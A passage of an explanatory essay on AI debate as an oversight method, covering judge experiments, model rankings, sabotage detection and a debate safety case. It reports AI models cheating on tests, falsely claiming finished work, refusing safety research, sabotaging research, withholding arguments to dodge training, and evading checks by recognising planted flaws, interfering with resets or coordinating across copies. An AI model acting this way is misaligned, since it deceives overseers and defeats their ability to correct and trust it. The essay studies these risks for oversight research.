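That saved a lot of human effort, but the people still involved were not fully independent of the models. They had master's degrees or doctorates in mathematics or computer science, and could use any tool, including language models, to understand a dispute. Nobody else examined the 1,201 answers that critics accepted, so nearly two thirds of the results depend on a single critic's agreement. That critic could at least compare the answer with its own, which had survived everyone's criticism.

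In one dispute, a model confused two ways of measuring the size of an operator, a mathematical object similar to a matrix. The critic pointed this out and the proposer conceded. All the judges upheld the criticism except GPT-3.5, which voted for the proposer even though it wrote in its explanation that the criticism was valid. Because of that vote, a person had to settle a point the debaters already agreed on.

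Judges were told that a concession confirms the criticism. This makes judging easy as long as models admit their mistakes, and these models had no reward for refusing to do so. In Kenton and colleagues' training experiments, critics soon learned to concede much less often. If proposers did the same, judges would more often have to work out the mathematics themselves, so judging might be harder with trained models than it was in this experiment.

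### From verdicts to a ranking

A model that answers 80% of easy questions successfully may be weaker than one that answers 60% of hard ones. Since nobody has labelled the questions by difficulty, Marro and colleagues estimate the difficulty and the models' strengths together. They use a Bradley–Terry model, a standard method for turning the results of contests into ratings. The probability that model *b* gives an answer that survives, on question *i* by author *a*, is

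P = σ(β_b − α_a − δ_{a,i}), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here β is a model's strength at answering, and α is its combined strength at writing hard questions and spotting errors. The last term, δ, accounts for a question being harder or easier than its author's usual ones.

In this small invented example, which leaves out δ, models X and Y answer questions from authors P and Q. The table shows how often the models' answers survive.

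| | P's questions | Q's questions |
|---|---|---|
| X | 90% (odds 9 to 1) | 75% (odds 3 to 1) |
| Y | 75% (odds 3 to 1) | 50% (odds 1 to 1) |

X's odds are three times Y's with either author, so β_X − β_Y = ln 3, or about 1.10. Both models' odds are three times lower on Q's questions than on P's, so α_Q − α_P is also 1.10. Only differences matter in the formula, so the researchers fix the scale by making the β values add up to zero. This gives:

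- β_X = 0.55 and β_Y = −0.55
- α_P = −1.65 and α_Q = −0.55

As a check, X on P's questions gets σ(0.55 + 1.65) = 0.90. On an Elo-like scale, where a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one, X leads Y by about 191 points.

Suppose a third model, Z, has answered only Q's questions and survives 60% of the time, which is odds of 1.5 to 1. On P's questions its odds should be three times as high, or 4.5 to 1, so it should survive about 82% of the time. The method can therefore compare models that have answered different questions. Real results are never this neat, so the researchers look for the values that best fit all of them, with a penalty for extreme values.

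The calculation can't detect errors that critics miss. If Q overlooks half the wrong answers, X's survival rate on Q's questions rises from 75% to 87.5% and Y's from 50% to 75%. The Bradley–Terry model would then underestimate the difficulty of Q's questions. Marro and colleagues considered scoring each model separately as a critic, but abandoned the idea because an easy question and a missed error produce the same result. A developer who sees only 95 rejections has the same problem.

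### How good are the rankings?

Marro and colleagues compared their ranking of eight models with the models' scores in three recent mathematics competitions. The rank correlations were between 0.82 and 0.85, where 1 would be perfect agreement. However, four of the models score above 80% in all three competitions and the other four score below 30%. A method that could tell these two groups apart, but ordered the models within each group at random, would reach an average correlation of 0.76. The result is therefore only weak evidence that the method can rank models of similar ability, which a new benchmark for the strongest models would have to do.

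The ratings also correctly predicted 92% of results on questions the researchers had held back, compared with 65% for always predicting the more common outcome. So the ratings are consistent, but they would be equally consistent if critics always missed the same errors.

The researchers also had each AI model replace the human final adjudicators. The ranking hardly changed, even with GPT-3.5 as adjudicator. They conclude that judging a specific criticism is much easier than answering the question. That may be true, but in about two thirds of the pairings the adjudicator could not affect the result, because the critic had accepted the answer or the proposer had not produced one.

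They also used a stronger model, GPT-5.4, in place of an answer key. GPT-5.4 judged the eight models' answers right between 16% and 99% of the time. When the same models acted as critics, their verdicts agreed with GPT-5.4's 88% to 96% of the time. The researchers take this to mean that even weak models are good at catching errors. However, if they calculated the F1 scores published next to these figures in the usual way, GPT-5.4 must have given the same verdict in nearly all the cases the critics judged. A critic that always gave that verdict would have done about as well, so the figures can't show that weak critics distinguish good answers from bad ones.

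A better check was to look for surviving answers that contradict each other, since at least one of the two must be wrong. GPT-5.4 found contradictions in 4.2% of pairs overall and in at most 0.4% of pairs from any two of the four strongest models. This check can reveal some missed errors, but not those that two models share.

The method is a promising way to rank models, but a ranking doesn't measure what share of the accepted answers is right. Its most useful feature for oversight may be that researchers can repeat it. Once there are stronger critics, researchers can have them examine answers that earlier critics accepted, and count the new errors they establish to see how much the earlier critics missed. A developer that keeps its debate transcripts could do the same. The results would come late, but perhaps soon enough to help the developer decide whether to keep using the method.

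### Checking AI-written research

Developers increasingly want AI models to do research, including research on AI safety. A model could mislead them by hiding small changes in its experiments that lead to a wrong conclusion. Yudelson, Oza and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Research Sabotage with Debate & Slopvestigators*, are testing whether debate helps an AI judge tell if research code has been secretly sabotaged, a task at which people do poorly. In November 2026 they reported that debate had little or no benefit over a single judge. Sending many agents to look for different kinds of sabotage seemed to work better, but the difference could have been due to chance.

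The project is still under way, so these results shouldn't count for much yet, but they show why developers can't assume that the gains on programming contests will carry over to other work. Sabotaged code should suit debate better than most research does, because the critic has something definite to find and the experimenters know whether it is there.

Debate might add little, one reason being that single AI checkers are improving quickly, and if one checker finds almost every error, a critic has few left to point out. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, measured the share of errors that AI checkers find in studies that evaluate government policies. The first checker to reach 99% did so in July 2026. Eighteen months earlier, the best checkers found around 30%.

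But 99% is only the share of errors the checker found, in a set of cases with one error each. A checker that reported every possible error in every paper would find them all and be useless. The researchers also measured how often reported errors were real, but with an earlier model. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) is more cautious about AI reviewers of AI-written papers, and warns against relying solely on the automated reviewer it tested. Finding an error of a known type may be easier than deciding whether a whole paper is sound.

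### Who uses debate now

No developer or government institute appears to use debate as a routine evaluation, judging by the system cards that developers publish about the testing of new models and the frameworks that set out their safety rules. Some may use it without saying so. The public documents that discuss debate treat it as a research topic.

Google DeepMind's August 2026 training study doesn't describe how the company trains or tests its products. Rohin Shah, a researcher there, agreed in an undated online comment that debate "doesn't work yet". He thought the main obstacle was that the models weren't capable enough, and that decent results in at least one area were more likely than not by the end of that year.

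UK AISI has published several documents on debate and related methods. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, by Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, sets out the assumptions behind debate and the research still needed to make it work. The institute's listed research interests also include new evaluation methods that imitate imperfect human judgement, including sandwiching.

The institute took a different approach when it tested whether four leading models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI company. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues confirmed no sabotage, although two Claude models often refused to help with safety research. Their summary of the methods does not mention debate.

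UK AISI has also asked researchers for problem sets and a benchmark that would make the transfer problem easier to study. The problem sets should realistically represent future safety research, and more capable models should do no better on them than weaker ones, or even do worse. The benchmark should be for methods that reward good research advice. Researchers could then at least test debate on tasks that resemble the intended use, while still having answers to score against.

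### What a standard test would report

There is no agreed standard test for debate, so developers who publish results can choose the comparison and the score that suit them. A standard report would start with the exact versions of the proposer, critic and judge, their instructions, and how well each does the task alone. For each condition, it would then give the share of wrong answers accepted and the share of right answers rejected.

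The next table shows how such a report might look for the company that uses a small trusted model to check database queries. All the rows are invented, and the first and fourth come from the earlier example with 280 right and 120 wrong queries.

| Condition | Wrong queries accepted | Right queries rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Judge sees only the query | 60% | 10% |
| Open consultancy | 65% | 6% |
| Two independent consultants | 52% | 7% |
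| Query and critic's opening statement | 28% | 6% |
| The same, after training on this judge's verdicts | 41% | 5% |
| The same, with an untrained critic told to mislead | 70% | 22% |

The first four rows show whether criticism helps and whether a second opinion would have helped as much. Together with the critic's own score, they cover part of the check that Elasky and colleagues propose. The simplest summary is the adapted agent score difference suggested earlier, which is the share of right queries accepted minus the share of wrong ones accepted. It is 66 points for the untrained critic and 54 for the trained one.

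The training row matters most to a company that wants to use the verdicts as rewards. A company that can't afford a training run could use best-of-*n* selection as a weaker substitute. The last row shows that, in this example, a dishonest critic would leave the judge worse off than having no critic.

A report should give separate figures for different types of task and for the longest and most complicated answers, where a flaw is hardest to find. It should also name the strongest debaters it covers, because Engels and colleagues expect oversight to succeed less often as the gap in ability grows.

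The report also has to state in advance what would make the developer stop. One way to set such a limit is to keep mixing answers with known flaws into the real work and count how many the judge catches. The company's judge caught 72% of wrong queries with the critic's help. If the company plants 100 flawed queries each month, it might decide to stop and investigate whenever the judge catches fewer than 60. As long as the true rate stays at 72%, this rule will cause a false alarm in less than 1% of months. If the rate falls to 50%, the company has about a 97% chance of noticing in the first month.

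A critic could recognise planted flaws and make an effort only on those, and tests that use them would not detect this. The company should therefore pick some accepted queries at random each month and have experts check them in full, even though this is slow. A fall in rejections that no expert check explains would also justify a closer look, as would judges' written assessments becoming much shorter, which happened when Kenton and colleagues trained models without a critic. For research plans and other fuzzy tasks, even experts may disagree about which answers are wrong, and then the company can't measure either error rate with much confidence.

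## The case for and against using debate until it fails

Planted errors can tell a developer when to stop using debate. Whether to start is a separate question, and researchers disagree about it. The case for interim use, meaning that a developer relies on debate while it works and expects it to fail later, has four premises:

1. Developers already need help supervising their models.
2. Debate improves supervision of models up to some level of ability.
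3. Models below that level can do useful work, above all research on how to align stronger ones, which means making them pursue what their developers intend.
4. When debate stops working, developers will notice, or the errors they miss will do little harm.

A developer who uses debate wastes only money if it doesn't improve supervision, but may end up worse off than one who never used it if it fails and nobody notices.

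### Supervision takes time

Buck Shlegeris (2024), in *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem*, thinks the central case for scalable oversight is a model that takes too many actions for people to investigate them all, even though they could understand any one of them after a long investigation. He considers this more central than the common example of a model so advanced that nobody could understand what it is doing. If scalable oversight were useful only for such advanced models, it could wait, because people can still understand most of what current models do given enough time. When there are too many actions to investigate, a method should be judged by how good a verdict it gives for each hour of human time.

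One example from the discussion of his post is an AI agent that fixes a bug and submits the new code. A reviewer has to rate the fix and decide whether it adds a security hole, which can mean reading parts of the program, the tests the agent wrote and the record of everything it tried. If each review took five hours and a company's agents submitted 400 changes a week, the company would need fifty full-time reviewers. If a critic could point to the suspicious line and a reviewer could check it in fifteen minutes, three reviewers would be enough.

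Shlegeris expects much of the risk from AI to come from early powerful models that aren't much smarter than people. He finds it implausible that a dangerous action by such a model would escape an investigation that used the whole project's budget, but it could easily be too subtle for a reviewer to catch in the time available. One of the researchers behind doubly-efficient debate agreed in the comments, and described that work as the purest quantitative case for debate. The researcher added that obfuscated arguments are what happens when the problem is no longer only one of quantity.

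Shlegeris himself says a developer might avoid the problem by judging fewer answers more carefully. If larger models learn more from each reward, the best way to train them may be to use far fewer verdicts and spend much more on each. That would weaken the case for debate in training, but it wouldn't help with live work, where every action that might do damage needs a verdict and the agents may have to wait for it.

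Supervisors clearly need some kind of help. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' own tests with impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. They add that many such errors are still fairly easy to catch. So for now the difficulty is mostly the amount of work to check, which is the problem debate is most likely to reduce.

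### When an unreliable debate still pays

Debate has helped some judges but not others, and a change of prompt or subject can remove the benefit. A developer should therefore expect debate to work on some questions and fail on others, without knowing which. It can still be worth using, as an invented example shows.

Suppose a model gives 200 wrong answers. A judge without help accepts 80 of them. With a working debate the judge accepts only 50. With a broken debate, in which the liar's arguments mislead the judge, the judge accepts 120. If debate is broken on a share *q* of the questions, the number of wrong answers accepted is

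50(1 − q) + 120q = 50 + 70q

This equals 80 when *q* is 30/70, or about 43%. Debate is therefore worth using as long as it is broken on fewer than 43% of the questions, which seems like a lenient threshold.

The break-even point depends on how badly a broken debate misleads the judge. If the judge in a broken debate accepted 180 of the 200, debate would stop being worth using once 23% of debates broke. If the judge did no worse than without help, debate would be worth using however often it broke, setting aside the expense of running it. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* models success as depending on the abilities of both the overseer and the system it oversees, so a developer who keeps the same judge while the debaters improve should expect *q*, the share of debates that break, to rise.

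The calculation also assumes that the developer gives the model the same amount of work as before. If debate is broken on 10% of questions, 57 wrong answers get through instead of 80. If the developer is pleased with this result and gives the model 50% more work, about 85 wrong answers will get through, which is more than at the start. This may still be a sensible trade, because the developer also gets 50% more good work.

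### Research done within the range

A method that fails for much stronger models could still be enough if developers use it to supervise the research that produces its replacement. Bowkis and colleagues describe such a plan in order to criticise it. The current AI agent and human researchers gather evidence on whether the next agent is scheming, which they define as covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. If the evidence is good enough, the developer deploys the next agent, which then helps to assess the one after it. The hope is that each agent is close enough in ability to the next to do this research. Debate would then have to supervise only an agent one step ahead of the last, rather than a system far beyond human ability.

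Buhl and colleagues also think incremental progress on debate is worthwhile even if developers mainly rely on AI agents to solve alignment, because debate could be part of how those agents work, and because people who understand alignment better can better judge the agents' solutions. An early system used under careful conditions might do the research that prevents a later one from causing a catastrophe.

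There is some evidence that AI agents can already do part of this research. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) covers ten kinds of failure and uses a human baseline of 28 people, all with at least a year of technical safety experience and a paper on the failure in question. Public benchmarks or automated auditing tools can measure all ten failures, and the paper warns that the results may not carry over to open-ended research that is hard to supervise. The researchers also did not test whether the improvements last after extensive further training on other tasks. The study therefore covers alignment research with measurable results, where debate is needed least.

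A model weak enough for debate to supervise might still speed up research a lot, though a sceptic can object that it would be too weak. Buhl and colleagues imagine a slightly superhuman agent that does one to two weeks of human work in a twelve-hour run. With one run a day, it would replace seven to fourteen researchers, if its results were right.

Whether that much help would be enough depends on how hard the remaining problem is, and two researchers disagree about this. Irving, now chief scientist at the organisation Resolution, debated Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longstanding pessimist about alignment, at the ILIAD III conference in August 2026. They began by taking turns stating beliefs and raising a hand to show how strongly they disagreed. According to gustaf's *Transcript* (2026), Yudkowsky said he expected "superalignment", the alignment of systems far more capable than people, to be beyond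 the reach of current human institutions or anything close to them. Irving signalled high disagreement.

Better data on judges wouldn't settle this disagreement. If Yudkowsky is right, a developer could supervise its research agents perfectly and still not get a solution to alignment, because the people who choose the research and act on it belong to the same institutions. Debate would then make the years before dangerous systems arrive more productive without changing the outcome. But if the problem is within reach and the main shortage is of competent research labour, a few years of reliable supervision could be very valuable.

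### Research that looks right

Bowkis and colleagues object that a research programme could produce a convincing solution with errors nobody detects, even if the problem is solvable. If the programme found no solution, everyone would know that it had failed.

In most sciences, later work exposes such errors. Many nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through a medium called the aether, until the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's theory of special relativity in 1905 made the idea untenable. Alignment researchers can't wait for later evidence that a safety assessment was overoptimistic, because that evidence would be a misaligned system already in use.

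Human researchers make undetected errors too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect AI agents' errors to be harder to find. Training on human approval leaves in place the mistakes that reviewers tend to miss. Agents also make mistakes that no reviewer would think to look for. For example, an agent might give a test for scheming the file name scheming_test.py, which would reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested.

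Debate seems a natural remedy, since a critic could look for exactly these mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that current forms of debate are sufficient. Three of the paper's four authors, including Irving, also wrote the debate safety case, so they are not hostile to the method.

They point out that splitting a hard question into parts doesn't remove the need for judgement. For example, one part might be how much an experiment on a model deliberately trained to misbehave reveals about the next agent. Experts will disagree about this, and splitting the question further won't make it answerable by logic alone. Debate would still help if each part were easier to judge than the whole, but nobody knows how often that is true of alignment research.

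The other difficulty is combining the parts. Debate treats a claim as the conclusion of a deductive argument, so a single false step is enough to refute it. A safety assessment instead draws on many uncertain findings, which may all share the same hidden weakness. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each give evidence that the next agent isn't scheming but all rely on one theory of how models behave.

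Some invented numbers show how much this can matter. Suppose a developer at first thinks it equally likely that the agent is scheming or not, and each paper's result is twice as likely if it isn't. Ten independent papers bring the odds to 1,024 to 1, which puts the probability of scheming at about 0.1%. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the shared theory is wrong and the papers show nothing. In that case the probability of scheming is still 50%, so overall it is

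0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 50% ≈ 5%

The risk is about fifty times what the developer thought, although every paper may be correct about what it measured. A critic who checks the papers one by one will find nothing to object to. It could instead question the theory the papers share, but if it is a copy of the model that wrote them, it may well take that theory for granted.

Bowkis and colleagues suggest having an agent periodically condense a body of research into a few new results, chosen so that another agent can predict the rest of the research from them. People would then have less to check and fewer hidden connections to worry about. Bowkis and colleagues also want researchers to develop oversight methods that can handle connected evidence, and to test those methods by sandwiching.

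### One error that outweighs the rest

The break-even calculation treats all errors as equally harmful. Suppose instead that one of the 200 wrong answers is a false assurance that the next model is safe to release, and that accepting it does as much damage as 1,000 ordinary errors. Debate is broken on 10% of the questions, far below the break-even point.

| | Judge alone | With debate |
|---|---|---|
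| Ordinary errors accepted, out of 199 | 80 | about 57 |
| Chance of accepting the false assurance, if it is on a random question | 40% | 28.5% |
| Expected damage in that case | 480 | 342 |
| Chance of accepting it, if it is on a question where debate is broken | 40% | 60% |
| Expected damage in that case | 480 | 656 |

Debate would still reduce the expected damage if the worst error were equally likely to appear anywhere, but there are good reasons to expect that error where debate fails. Judging a whole model's safety resembles the tasks on which debate works much less than solving a programming problem does. A model trying to get the assurance accepted would also use whatever argument the judge handles worst. In this example, debate increases the expected damage if the worst error does more than about 116 times as much damage as an ordinary one.

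The developer's monthly checks would give no warning, since they would correctly report that debate works on 90% of questions.

Comparing debate with an unaided judge makes sense for ordinary work, but it is a poor test when the question is whether to release a dangerous system, because a 28.5% chance of wrongly saying yes is hardly more acceptable than a 40% chance. The developer could instead keep that question out of debate and use debate only where no single error can do so much damage.

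### A safety case in which errors stay small

In 2025, Buhl and colleagues sketched the safety case a developer would need to rely on debate in such a setting. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Much of the evidence it requires doesn't exist yet, and one purpose of the sketch is to identify what is missing.

The system is a slightly superhuman AI agent that does AI research inside the company that built it. The danger is that it sabotages the research, for instance by inventing data. The agent works in a data centre with no outside connection. Developers send it a question, such as how to organise a model's stored context for a certain task, and it may use the machines freely for perhaps twelve hours. It then returns something like a research paper, and the developers reset the data centre. A second copy of the model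 answers researchers' questions but can't run code. That copy would need a separate safety case that covers manipulation of the staff.

The argument makes four claims:

1. Training has brought the debaters close to the best play available in the game, so that neither could gain much by changing its strategy.
2. When both debaters play that well, the system gives wrong answers in at most a small share ε′ of cases.
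3. While the system is in use, its error rate stays below a slightly higher limit, ε, because training continues.
4. A system with an error rate of ε can't cause unacceptable harm in this setting.

#### Playing as well as it can

Developers can see that training has levelled off, but they can't tell from the flat curve whether the model is unable to improve or is deliberately avoiding improvement, which is called exploration hacking. For example, a model might always withhold a strong counterargument to keep people from learning about it, so training never rewards that counterargument or makes it more common.

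The safety case therefore needs an exploration guarantee, meaning evidence that the model isn't passing up large rewards. One idea is to freeze one debater and keep training its opponent against it. If the frozen debater's reward hardly falls, it probably wasn't holding back. Another is to use best-of-*n* selection with a trusted model to estimate how much reward further training should yield. Buhl and colleagues say that nobody yet knows how to obtain a robust guarantee, and they call this a major gap. In its forum version of the paper, UK AISI adds that it strongly expects developers to need new methods for examining models' internals.

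They prefer this problem to detecting scheming directly because it is better defined. It requires showing that the model is earning about as much reward as it could, without having to say what counts as a hidden aim. The guarantee is only as useful as the reward, though. If the judge rewards wrong answers, a model that explores thoroughly will find more ways to exploit this.

#### Why the best play should be honest

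The agent's research has no answer key, so Buhl and colleagues compare debate with an imaginary process that would take far too much computation to run. It would write out every possible argument and counterargument, and ask a simulated human judge about the end of every branch. The developer has to show that debate gives nearly the same answers as this process, and that the process is nearly always right.

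Obfuscated arguments are the main threat to the match between the two. The sketch relies on prover-estimator debate to deal with them, so it also depends on that protocol's stability condition. Buhl and colleagues think that if the condition failed, the protocol would give no answer, which would make debate less useful but not unsafe. For a developer, this is probably the best way for debate to fail, because it is impossible to overlook.

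The imaginary process might also give wrong answers. Some truths may have no step-by-step argument to support them. A dishonest debater might also change the meaning of a word between parts of an argument, and a judge who sees only one part at a time wouldn't notice. Cross-examination prevents this trick, but prover-estimator debate doesn't. The human judgements also have to be free of large systematic errors, and Buhl and colleagues expect this to be one of the hardest parts of the case.

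#### Training that never stops

A model might behave well during training but differently once people rely on it. The proposal is to keep training it while it is in use. Every answer and action goes through debate, and the developer regularly retrains the model on the verdicts, so it faces the same pressure towards honesty as before.

The finished paper gets a stricter check, in which a version of the model trained as a checker debates several times whether the paper contains untrue claims. The company uses the paper only if it passes every time. If each debate had an independent 25% chance of missing a false claim, five debates would all miss it about 0.1% of the time. But repeating the debate doesn't help if the claim exploits a mistake the judge always makes.

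#### Keeping the harm within bounds

Continued training corrects a model only after it has made mistakes, so the argument requires a low-stakes setting. Buhl and colleagues take this idea from Christiano, who defines it as a setting where a small number of decisions can do only a small amount of damage. Let ρ be a limit on what a single decision can cost, *k* the delay before retraining and *T* the number of decisions. If the reward were always right, the total loss compared with an aligned system would grow no faster than

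ρk√T

Four times as many decisions would then only double the loss, so the average loss per decision would keep falling. But the reward is wrong in up to a share ε′ of cases, and this adds a second term:

ρk√T + ρε′T

The second term grows in proportion to the number of decisions, however long training continues. With an ε′ of 1% and a million decisions, it is 10,000 times the worst loss from a single decision. A company can tolerate this if the worst loss is a wasted afternoon of computing. If a single decision could be catastrophic, ρ is enormous and the formula offers no protection. This is the same problem as the false assurance in the table.

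Buhl and colleagues assume that each remaining error is as harmful as it could be, and ask how many bad actions it would take to sabotage a piece of research. Suppose a run consists of 1,000 actions, each with a 1% chance of being bad, and effective sabotage requires 30 bad ones. The expected number of bad actions is 10, and if they occur independently, the chance of 30 or more is less than one in a million.

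However, a saboteur's errors wouldn't be independent. Over a hundred such runs, an average error rate of 1% allows 1,000 bad actions, and thirty of them could fall in the same run. The developer would need a limit that holds for each run. Resetting the data centre should make it harder to spread a plan over several runs, but Buhl and colleagues note that the agent might interfere with the reset, or that successive copies might coordinate without contact because they reason in the same way. An agent could also mislead people gradually with statements that are all technically true.

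### How much work is low-stakes?

Buhl and colleagues don't think current techniques support a strong argument of this kind. They also say that the most dangerous superhuman systems will probably be in high-stakes settings, where the last two of their claims don't hold. In those settings, the system could propose many possible actions and debate them before carrying any out, but they expect this to solve only part of the problem.

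Even in the intended setting, it is debatable how much of the useful work is low-stakes. The data centre limits what the agent can do directly, but not what people do with its results. Engineers will probably find out that a paper about storing context is wrong when they use the method and it performs poorly. But if a paper wrongly reports that a new alignment technique works, the company may train its next model with that technique and then trust the model.

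This is the weakest point in the case for interim use. Alignment research is the main reason to rely on debate for a while, and its most valuable results are the ones developers would base large decisions on. Debate is easier to justify for the many smaller tasks in this research, such as writing code, running experiments and looking for faults in tests, where a mistake does little harm or is soon noticed. People would still have to decide for themselves what the results imply about the next model, and Bowkis and colleagues expect them to make mistakes there too.

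### Debaters that can't be trusted

Critics also object that rewarding a model's statements doesn't change its goals. A model with a hidden aim could learn to win debates while waiting for a better opportunity. Defenders can answer that a model can never safely stop behaving well while its training continues, and that an exploration guarantee would reveal whether it was holding back in the meantime. UK AISI claims only that this solves the problem well enough in low-stakes settings. It isn't a general answer to scheming, and the exploration guarantee doesn't exist yet.

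The plan that Bowkis and colleagues describe needs a first agent that isn't scheming. They set sabotage aside to concentrate on honest mistakes, so their criticism adds to any worries about deception. *Quick thoughts on “scalable oversight” / “super-human feedback” research* describes a "chicken-and-egg" problem with scalable oversight in general. People want AI assistance to establish that a system is safe, but they have to trust the assistance first.

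Debate avoids some of this circularity because neither debater has to be trustworthy, as long as the two don't cooperate against the judge. A developer could partly test this by instructing one debater to lie, but that wouldn't show whether two copies of a model with a hidden aim would cooperate.

### Using debate alongside other methods

Other methods may keep working after debate fails. Keeping a system offline and limiting what it can do doesn't require anyone to follow its arguments, so it could still work when the judge no longer can. Methods that examine a model's internal workings might also catch a model that lies with flawless arguments. But confinement doesn't show a company whether a paper the system produces is correct. Buhl and colleagues use confinement to limit the harm from errors and debate to make errors rarer. They think a decent safety case could combine several flawed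 arguments if the arguments are independent, but that independence needs to be checked, as the ten papers that shared a theory show.

*Quick thoughts on “scalable oversight” / “super-human feedback” research* suggests a combination that would also change the break-even sum. People judge a system once without AI help and once with it, and deploy it only if they judge it safe both times. In the example with 200 wrong answers, the judge would first record a verdict alone and then another after the debate, and a wrong answer would have to pass both times. At most 50 could pass when debate works, and at most 80 when it is broken, instead of 120. The false assurance would have at most a 40% chance of being accepted, even on a question where debate is broken. With this rule, a failed debate can't lead the developer to accept more wrong answers than the judge would have accepted alone.

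The rule can reject more correct work than either verdict alone. In the earlier example with database queries, the judge alone rejected 10% of the correct ones and the judge with a critic rejected 6%, so together they could reject up to 16%. The rule also requires a full human review each time, which gives up the saving in human time that Shlegeris considers the main purpose of these methods. A company couldn't apply it to 400 code changes a week, but it could apply it to the few decisions each year that might do irreversible damage. For those decisions, the second verdict guards against a debate that has failed without anyone noticing, though this protection is only as good as people's unaided judgement.
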